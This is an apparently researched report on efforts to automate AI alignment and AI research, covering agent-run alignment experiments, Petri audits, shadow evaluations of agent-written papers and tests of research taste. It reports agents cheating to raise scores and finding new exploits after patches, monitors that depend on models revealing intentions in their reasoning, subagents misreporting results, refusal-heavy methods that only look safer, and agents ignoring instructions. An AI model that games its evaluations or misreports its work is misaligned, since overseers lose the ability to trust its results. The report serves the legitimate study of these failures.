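A model can do better on a benchmark without behaving better, so the researchers tested each winning method in three other ways. They tried it on a benchmark the agents had never seen, such as one in which the model has to resist hidden instructions while operating software tools. They applied it to a larger model, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behavior, talks to the tested model for several turns, and passes the conversation to a judge.

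The methods improved on the untrained model on all ten unseen benchmarks, and the gains held on the larger models. In the Petri audits, the methods did better for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

These gains depended on using several benchmarks at once. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, the method closed 2% and −12% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model became worse. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each with a different benchmark, and again almost nothing carried over. The agents and the time per method were the same as before, and each team had a clear score. Whether the work produced a safer model or only a better test result depended on which scores people had chosen.

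All ten winning methods also lowered the model's score for following precise instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The team rejected any method that clearly damaged this ability, the model's general knowledge or its grade-school math. But the check missed these drops because it used only 200 questions, too few to detect a fall smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic says the accepted methods did not degrade capabilities. A second version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), claims only that the methods largely preserve capability.

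### Aligning a stronger model

Chen and colleagues then reversed the roles and had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. This time, Sonnet had to reduce all ten failures together. It could write only training data, not new training methods, and its score came from a Petri audit.

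In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72% after Anthropic's full procedure. Sonnet 5 needed about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its standard procedure.

The two procedures had different aims, though. Anthropic's standard training has to address many problems outside these ten, such as political bias, which Sonnet 5 could ignore. The Petri audit also favors the agent's data, because Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours raising that score. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already had some alignment training. Even so, this is a much better result on a production-grade model than the 0.5 points in April, and it suggests that agents could soon do a useful part of this work.

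### Attempts to game the score

Agents in both experiments tried to raise their scores by cheating. In August, a monitoring model read the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%), none of which became a reported method. Wen and colleagues give no rate for April. They disqualified the entries they caught, but none of the researchers had predicted the tactics, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the environment.

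The 2.4% rate counts only cases the monitor could recognize. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that later models may not. In the April results, some methods that exploited accidental patterns in the math and code data also did well on the harder questions that the researchers had set aside to expose such shortcuts. Testing on different questions of the same type may therefore not be enough, so Wen and colleagues recommend using entirely new datasets.

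### How well a score stands in for alignment

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical for problems whose outcomes can be graded. They think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The August paper makes the more modest claim that automating work on well-characterized failures may be practical in the near term.

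The main objection is that no score measures alignment itself. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper for the UK's AI Security Institute. People want to know whether a model will do something harmful after its release, and they can't safely find out by releasing it and watching. So researchers rely on proxies, such as honesty under test conditions, and then have to judge how much these reveal about the model's behavior in the world. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people make systematic mistakes in such judgments and often don't discover them.

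Optimization makes the gap more serious. According to Goodhart's law, as described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), an imperfect proxy breaks down under strong optimization pressure. A benchmark that is a fair guide to honesty for models not trained to pass it might become a poor one after agents have tested 150 methods against it and kept the best.

The August data contain some hints of this. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. Petri rates bad behavior from 1 to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winning method 5.7, so the winner showed no visible gain in honesty over the mid-ranked method. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Eight audited methods are too few to show that the gains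 level off, and the researchers leave the question open.

A clearer example comes from two week-long runs in which agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The easiest way for a model to appear safer is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers foresaw this and rejected any method that made the model refuse too much. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed this check, and the best method that passed scored 21.6. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a much less helpful model with more than twice the score. Researchers can only add such checks for side effects they have thought of.

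Chen and colleagues respond to Bowkis and colleagues by arguing that their own kind of research is comparatively safe to automate, because a method's success is measured on benchmarks fixed in advance and an agent therefore has no fallible human judge to mislead. That is a fair reply for individual methods. But people still had to judge which benchmarks to combine, and the runs with only one benchmark show how much depended on that choice.

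Bowkis and colleagues also worry about errors that many pieces of evidence share. In August, Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, held the audit conversations and judged them. If Claude models share a blind spot for something like subtle flattery, they might miss it at every step. The unseen benchmarks reduce this risk, since outside researchers built most of them and some use simple rules instead of a judging model.

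Another weakness of PGR is that calculating it requires the correct labels, which the researchers had because people can do the task. If people ever have to supervise a model whose work is beyond them, nobody will have those labels, and there will be no ceiling to compare with. People would have to trust a method because it did well in the experiment, without being able to calculate its score on the new work. This matters for Anthropic's larger plan to use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to judge research that has no clear score. One method worked on chat and math but then failed on code, which is a reason for caution about using methods where they can't be scored.

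None of this refutes Wen and colleagues' claim, because they limit it to problems with a gradable outcome. Bowkis and colleagues themselves list the April study as an example of early automation, in which agents optimize a measure while people set the targets and judge whether the measure is still meaningful. Within those limits, there is good evidence that agents can find strong methods cheaply. The evidence that a laboratory could use the methods is weaker, with one null result and one near match on a narrow set of failures. The researchers also have not tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

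### Who writes the measures

If evaluation is the new bottleneck, it matters whether agents can design evaluations too. Li, Jin and colleagues tested this at Meta in October in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). They asked an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks of research ability, and let it revise them ten times based on other models' scores and a reviewing model's criticism.

Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark that was too easy to be of much use, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it. When a person asked in one sentence for a test of whether authors' replies resolve peer reviewers' objections, Opus 5 scored 83 on the resulting benchmark. When the person also wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material, Opus 5's score fell to 66, and the benchmark still passed every quality check.

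The comparison is limited because there was only one undirected run, in which the agent chose its own subject. A harder benchmark is also not necessarily more accurate. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as models improve. So far, though, having a person who knew what to measure and how to measure it has made a large difference, even for research skills, which are probably easier to define than honesty.

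New or rare failures are harder still, because there may be no benchmark for an agent to improve on. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. *Alignment is not solved* proposes that people write a grading rubric, have agents optimize against it, and revise it until it is hard to exploit. People would have to work on the rubric in every round, and the April agents kept finding exploits after each repair.

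Some failures would also take much longer to measure. In August each method trained for half an hour, so a team could try about 150 in two days. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when an agent works for days at a time, and think observing them reliably may take many such runs. Agents could then test only a handful of methods in the time they now take to test hundreds.

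## Open research questions: shadow evaluations and Epoch AI's own work

An open research question is an *unscored task*, one whose result only informed judgment or later events can grade. A program can time training code or score a retrained model, but it can't reliably grade the answer to an open research question. Two groups tested agents on such tasks in the second half of 2026. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the answers. Epoch AI gave agents assignments from its staff's work and graded the results by hand.

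### The case against benchmarks and peer review

The builder of a benchmark decides in advance what counts as success. A researcher with an open question has to choose which hypotheses to test, decide what evidence would settle them, and notice when an approach has failed and it is time to start over. An agent can't make those decisions by raising a score a little at a time. Yet results on easily verified tasks have prompted speculation that AI is about to start improving itself, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology's plain-language account of its study.

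Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers grade them without knowing who wrote them. The company Sakana sent three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it by prior agreement. Intology reported that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped prepare that manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers.

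Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence of research ability. Submissions have grown so fast that conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, and many reviewers are inexperienced or know little about the subject. NeurIPS, another of the largest AI conferences, asks its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The two figures are compatible. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and only 12 are the same, each rejects 13 that the other accepted, making 26 disagreements.

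AI-written papers cost little to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Anyone who heard only about those would badly overrate the system. If each paper had a one-in-five chance of acceptance, ten submissions would bring at least one acceptance about 89% of the time.

### How the shadow evaluations worked

In a *shadow evaluation*, an agent tries to answer the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, because they are neither online nor in its training data. The authors have spent months on the question, so they can judge in detail whether the agent made progress. This setup also resembles how many forecasters expect AI to speed up research, with people handing over whole projects and judging the results.

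Shadow evaluations are a kind of open-world evaluation. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes these as evaluations that use a small number of long, realistic tasks, with people reading the agents' logs afterward. People often step in during the run, so an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA need not count as a failure of ability.

Both papers were submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Kirgis and colleagues call one the Personas paper. Its team, which included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can control separately by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This is partly an alignment question, because a model's personality affects how readily it games its training or takes actions nobody approved. The agent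 had to produce a method for shifting behavior, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and a test of whether they influence a behavior it had not trained for.

The other paper concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables such as patient records. These models work from labeled examples in their input. If new patients differ from those examples, accuracy can fall without anyone noticing, because the true outcomes often arrive late or never. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to use something specific to this type of model.

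The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions). The agent had $3,000 of model credits, computing time for experiments, a virtual computer and access to the web. It could also start subagents, which are separate sessions of the model that take on part of the job. One subagent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agent could also use three outside AI review tools.

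The team stepped in three times. It worked around a bug in OpenClaw, asked the agents to rewrite papers that were nearly unreadable, and extended the deadline from five days to six. At the original deadline, the agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewers still rated "Weak Reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time.

### The grades

The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
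|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In his experience these particular signals don't work either, but he objected to drawing a general claim from a few failures. The agent recommended a simpler alarm instead, which he considered a repeat of earlier work. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in data but only 0.60 on real ones.

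David Africa of the AI Security Institute found the choices in the Personas paper just as hard to justify. The agent had picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a stated principle, and measured each one mainly by counting words typical of it. A model trained on formal text will use more formal words, so the measure is close to circular. The paper also reported that changing the weights worked no better than an existing method, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs. Africa could not see what practical problem the new approach solved.

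Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators before the runs. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak accept.

### What the agents did well

Survey respondents were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering. Nine of the 11 people who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve. But the agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments over hundreds of hours of processor time, and produced complete typeset papers. When four rented machines in the TabPFN run kept crashing, the agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The only obstacle the agents could not overcome was the bug in OpenClaw.

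Both graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Africa found one side result interesting. Training a model on the style of misaligned answers, without the harmful content, did not make it misbehave more widely, although earlier research might have led people to expect it would.

There was no sign in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. They dropped attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The agents behaved better than Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, some of which tried to cheat, possibly because there was no numerical target to exploit. An agent could still have tried to deceive its reviewing subagent, though.

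### Five recurring failures

If the first ideas were good and the engineering worked, the agents must have gone wrong somewhere between the two. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five failures, all in how the agents managed the project.

The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. The TabPFN agent tested its ideas almost entirely on artificial changes to data and used naturally changed datasets only in its last experiments, to support a conclusion it had already reached. Its paper cited 36 works, while the authors' paper cites 69. Both agents also relied too heavily on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the outside tools. It had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited that verdict in their final reports although the other reviews were far more negative.

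The agents rarely improved their research in response to criticism. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, mostly narrowing its claims and adding caveats, and received a "Weak Reject" every time. Yet the agents' final self-reviews contained many of the objections that the human graders later raised. In its review of the Personas paper, for instance, the agent noted that the traits were hand-picked and unusually easy to tell apart. The reviews listed serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

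The Personas agent did sometimes act on criticism. After its paper scored 3 out of 10 in the first review, it ran stronger experiments. One of them gave a rival method the same training budget and overturned the paper's main claim, but the agent had no better idea to replace it. Africa observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." Kirgis and colleagues call this a failure of creative problem solving, but some of their coauthors think the agents reasoned badly or became locked into an early belief.

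Epoch AI's *Our latest benchmark suggests AI struggles to learn from experience* provides related evidence from Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 attempts at the game, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned.

Backtracking was a related weakness. The agents reran experiments and fixed local mistakes, but neither abandoned its whole approach while it still had plenty of time. The Personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It got early positive results with the first, dropped the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh approach, it wrote a paper arguing that what it had been asked to build was impossible.

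The agents could have started over with a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, and they routinely used subagents for other purposes. But the task may have encouraged a negative paper, since the agents had to write a paper and had no way to report that they had failed to find an answer. The Personas agent also tried a new method during its extra day, in a nine-hour experiment that failed decisively.

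Poor use of resources made all this worse. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check their budgets at any time and had instructions to use what was left. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Claude also stopped early in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment, so the problem isn't limited to writing papers. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have learned from human data how much work fits into an hour, though an agent, unlike a person, can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

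The agents also lost track of their instructions. NeurIPS allows nine pages, and both papers ran onto a tenth, so the conference would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest review tool it had. The instructions required 48 hours of exploration before any writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The agents acknowledged the time rules early but later ignored them.

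A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the scaffold periodically condenses the earlier text, and instructions can be lost. The OpenClaw bug probably made this worse. It forced the scaffold to reset the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two runs failed in the same ways even though one had far more resets. But this is weak evidence, since there was only one run at each number of resets.

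### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

A poor scaffold could make a good model look bad. Two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators thought this might explain a failed run, so Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models, with the same time and money. If the agent stopped early, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper, gave the agent the review and restarted the work.

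GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake, spending its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to try different hypotheses and began a larger test of one candidate only when little remained. It then had a few hundred dollars for writing, and its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices.

The paper again contributed nothing new, reporting a negative result from experiments that were too small. But the agent had recorded its hypotheses in advance, and it found and used a dataset that had changed in the real world, which Opus 4.8 had mostly avoided. Changing both the model and the scaffold therefore altered how the agent failed but did not bring it much closer to an answer. The scaffold is probably not the main reason the agent failed, although the team spent less time adapting Codex than OpenClaw.

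Using a stronger model to repair the scaffold didn't work either. After two pilot runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to rewrite OpenClaw's instructions to prevent the same failures. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single run, much as the research agents had drawn large conclusions from small experiments. Giving Opus 4.8 more reasoning did help. In the pilots, it had worked without extended reasoning, skimmed the literature and written papers so poor that the team did not send them to the graders.

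### How much two papers can establish

Two papers are a very small sample, and both required a new method or concept. Agents might do better on papers that modestly extend existing work, as many published papers do.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. In an aside he would have left out of a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A reviewer without a competing paper might not have minded. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These are good reasons to distrust a close decision, but these decisions weren't close. Much of the criticism, such as the objection that a paper drew a general conclusion from a few failed signals, doesn't depend on which approach the grader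 preferred.

The AI reviewers agreed that the papers weren't good enough, which seems to support the human verdict. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use them to train better research agents. It would also mean these agents had a usable check on their work for days and still couldn't improve it enough, which would count against the view that ease of checking matters most. But a verdict of "Weak Reject" gives far less guidance than a training time, since it hardly changes when the paper gets slightly better.

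The agents had less time than the original authors, who spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that each agent had to answer only one question from a larger paper, and that neither Opus 4.8 run used up its budget. They expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same flaws.

Newer models are a bigger uncertainty. The team could not test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI R&D. The team plans to run GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers, but by November all three had successors.

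### Rediscovering a published method

Another test, InnovationEval, also leaves the search open but scores the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which Epoch AI introduced in October. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

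The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. That figure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the writing or the choice of topic, so it avoids the main objection to the shadow evaluations. As in Prime Intellect's speedrun with a novelty check, the agents could measure their results but had no known way to improve them. However, this early version of InnovationEval has only one target, and a different technique might have been easier to find.

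### Epoch AI's real-work test

Epoch AI's test began with one employee, Anson Ho, who later worked on the taxonomy of AI R&D tasks. In February 2026 he asked the best available agents to do parts of his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the approach of choosing tasks that people do regularly, judging how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise as models improve. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

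Epoch AI then expanded this into a collection called the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Epoch AI's staff graded the output by hand against a rubric of what they would expect from a colleague. A model's score is the share of the rubric it satisfied, and 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

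Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, each averaging 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have satisfied the easier items on each list. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

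In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's leading model rose 17 points within weeks, while that of OpenAI's stayed the same. Yet the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, so those benchmarks evidently don't measure something that matters in this kind of work.

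None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

No model passes any task partly because Epoch AI removes from the collection tasks that models can do. It had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks will always make models appear to fall short of the standard, so the scores on the remaining tasks are more informative than the lack of passes.

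The test is also an imperfect guide to AI R&D. Epoch AI studies AI but doesn't train frontier models, and some of its standards are house style. When staff asked for a graphic and supplied many examples, Fable 5.1 put in so much information that its chart was hard to read, whereas an Epoch AI designer made a simple one. That failure is weak evidence of whether a model can improve a training method. Planning research projects and running pilot experiments are much closer to what an AI laboratory does.

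### Which failures remain in the newer models

Hong found that on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Relying on a first attempt resembles what the Personas agent did when it settled on a method after five hours, so this weakness has outlasted at least one generation of models. Reusing existing ideas is also familiar, but the agents in August began with reasonable hypotheses and ran short of ideas only after those failed. Epoch AI's result suggests that newer models still have trouble producing something original, but it doesn't show how they would respond to ten rounds of criticism.

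Poor judgment about results has persisted too. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models and set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a flaw in its own setup. The TabPFN agent had made a similar mistake when it took the failure of its few attempts as proof that nothing could work.

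The models' preference for their own output may be a step backward from August, when the reviewing subagents were too lenient but never accepted a paper. A model that ranks its own draft above better human work is a poor judge of when to stop revising. A separate model that doesn't know whose work it is reviewing might avoid this problem.

Newer models seem better at using the time they have, at least when there is a score to raise. In Prime Intellect's August trial, Fable 5 kept improving its training recipe for almost nine days. It is unclear whether Fable 5.2 would keep working as long on a paper that its reviewers rejected every time, because it would have to decide for itself what to try next.

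There is the least evidence about instruction drift. Epoch AI describes frontier models as reliable on well-defined tasks, which suggests they follow clear instructions on short tasks. In August, the agents also acknowledged their instructions at first and broke them only over the following days.

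## Choosing the next experiment: tests of research taste

Research taste covers several decisions, from picking a problem to judging what a result means and whether to carry on. *TastyBench*, a small benchmark from December 2025, separates strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). Nearly all tests so far cover only tactical taste. Forecasters care about taste because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them, though progress might speed up even without better taste.

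Research taste is hard to test because nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out. Suppose a team has two ideas and enough computing time for one. It tries the first and gets a small gain. Without a result for the second, nobody can say whether the team chose well. A tester has to supply the missing result, and each way of doing so has a weakness.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic used a model's judgment in place of the missing outcome. It reviewed Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether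 the model or the researcher had the better idea.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. In April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64%.

Anthropic picked detours for this test, meaning moments at which the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so a model could often win by suggesting almost any other sensible step. The result therefore doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that wins 64% of comparisons at detours and 20% at good moves would come out ahead overall only if detours made up more than two-thirds of a researcher's decisions. Anthropic doesn't report how common detours are.

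Hindsight affects both sets of moments. The judge has the outcome of the researcher's step, but nobody carried out the model's step, which might have wasted more time than the detour. The judge and the models it evaluates are also all Claude models, so they may favor the same steps.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because every model was tested on the same moments, with the same selection bias. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because, with only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

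### Running the rejected options

If experiments are short enough, a tester can run the rejected options too. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Research Preference Models*, using an agent that works on machine-learning tasks by repeatedly modifying its best program so far. At each step, the agent wrote 15 modified programs but had time to train only one. To choose it, a preference model compared the programs in a knockout tournament, taking into account the scores of earlier attempts, and the agent ran the winner. The preference model was an ordinary language model with no extra training.

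The researchers tested the preference model on 20 tasks, scoring each so that 0 is the worst result by any agent and 1 is the best published result. After 24 hours, an agent that picked candidates at random averaged 0.684. An agent using the preference model averaged 0.711, and a version that first ran five-minute pilot experiments averaged 0.729. Both versions reached the random agent's final average in about 15 hours.

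Foster and colleagues also ran all 15 candidates at every step and kept the best, without counting the extra computing time. The resulting agent averaged 0.748, so the plain preference model captured about 40% of the available gain and the version with pilots about 70%. Even choosing the best candidate every time raised the score by only 9%, which suggests that the agent's supply of ideas held it back more than its choices among them. But the candidates were judged only by their immediate scores, and a researcher with good taste sometimes accepts a worse result now to open up a better line of work.

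The benefit of the pilots was clearer in a separate test on 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs. Three frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, picked the better candidate 65% to 67% of the time just by reading the plans and code. Combining their reasoning raised this to 69%, a five-minute pilot raised it to 79%, and a four-hour pilot raised it to 84%. The "better" candidate was the one whose later modifications scored highest, which is a biased measure because the original search had spent more effort on candidates that scored well early.

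In both of these tests, someone else had set the problem. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let six models decide what to investigate. Each model read a recent paper on language processing, proposed five small experiments and ranked them. Other agents then attempted all 415 proposals, and three models judged the results.

The agents' first choice was the judges' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment each agent had written down first worked about as well, so there is no evidence that the ranking helped. The agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank their proposals in roughly the order they had written them. The proposals were often good, and the judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. However, only about 5% opened a new direction, and 44% matched lists of obvious follow-ups. Models supplied all these ratings and no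 people took the test, so nobody knows whether researchers would rank their own ideas better.

### Predicting which idea will work

Published papers contain many comparisons with known results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper, such as two ways to get around a model's safety training. They removed the results and asked which method had done better on more benchmarks.

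GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for searching older papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 pairs that were also given to experts in language processing, a majority vote of five experts was right 49% of the time and the trained system 64%. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, much less than they would before committing months to a project.

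*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model trained for the task was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training.

This measure is limited because published ideas are a filtered sample. Researchers rarely publish ideas that fail completely, and they describe their methods after they know the results. Wen, Si and colleagues therefore also tested their system on 33 pairs built from unpublished projects. It was right on 21 of them (63.6%), but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

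Being able to forecast results accurately isn't enough to choose which experiment to run. If everyone can predict that a method will gain half a point, testing it teaches them little. A less promising idea might be more worth testing if the result would show which of two explanations is right.

### Expert opinion, citations and what happens after execution

Many research ideas have no benchmark, so testers often ask experts to rate them. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested these ideas in practice. They recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from topics the researcher had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the agent. The researchers each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short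 paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then rated the finished projects.

| Average rating, 1 to 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but that lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and the final ratings are still opinions, though better informed than the initial ones.

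In most cases, the study found only a weak correlation between experts' ratings of a proposal and the ratings of the finished project. For ratings of how exciting AI ideas were, the correlation was moderately negative. If experts can't tell from a proposal how well a project will go, agreeing with them doesn't necessarily show that a model has good taste.

In the *TASTE* benchmark, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to make expert opinion more reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and researchers in that field scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments made after discussion, and only pairs of proposals scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The remaining 92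 pairs had an estimated agreement of 77%.

Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the best models at other kinds of work. The margin of error is about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little. Filtering for pairs on which experts agree also does not ensure that the experts are right about them.

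Models can also be too generous when judging proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, using reviewers' soundness ratings as the standard. According to Kanke, the models were strongly biased toward approval. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), eight models chose among possible follow-ups to existing research and often preferred directions that the original authors had not recommended. This shows a difference in taste, but nobody can say whose taste was better without running the alternatives.

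Using citations to judge research ideas avoids the need for an expert panel. *TastyBench* ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. All the papers proposed ways to improve language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared descriptions of the methods in pairs, without seeing the results, and all three predicted the ranking badly. When Gemini saw the papers' full introductions and methods sections, its ranking improved to a correlation of 0.525 with the real one, but those sections often discuss the results.

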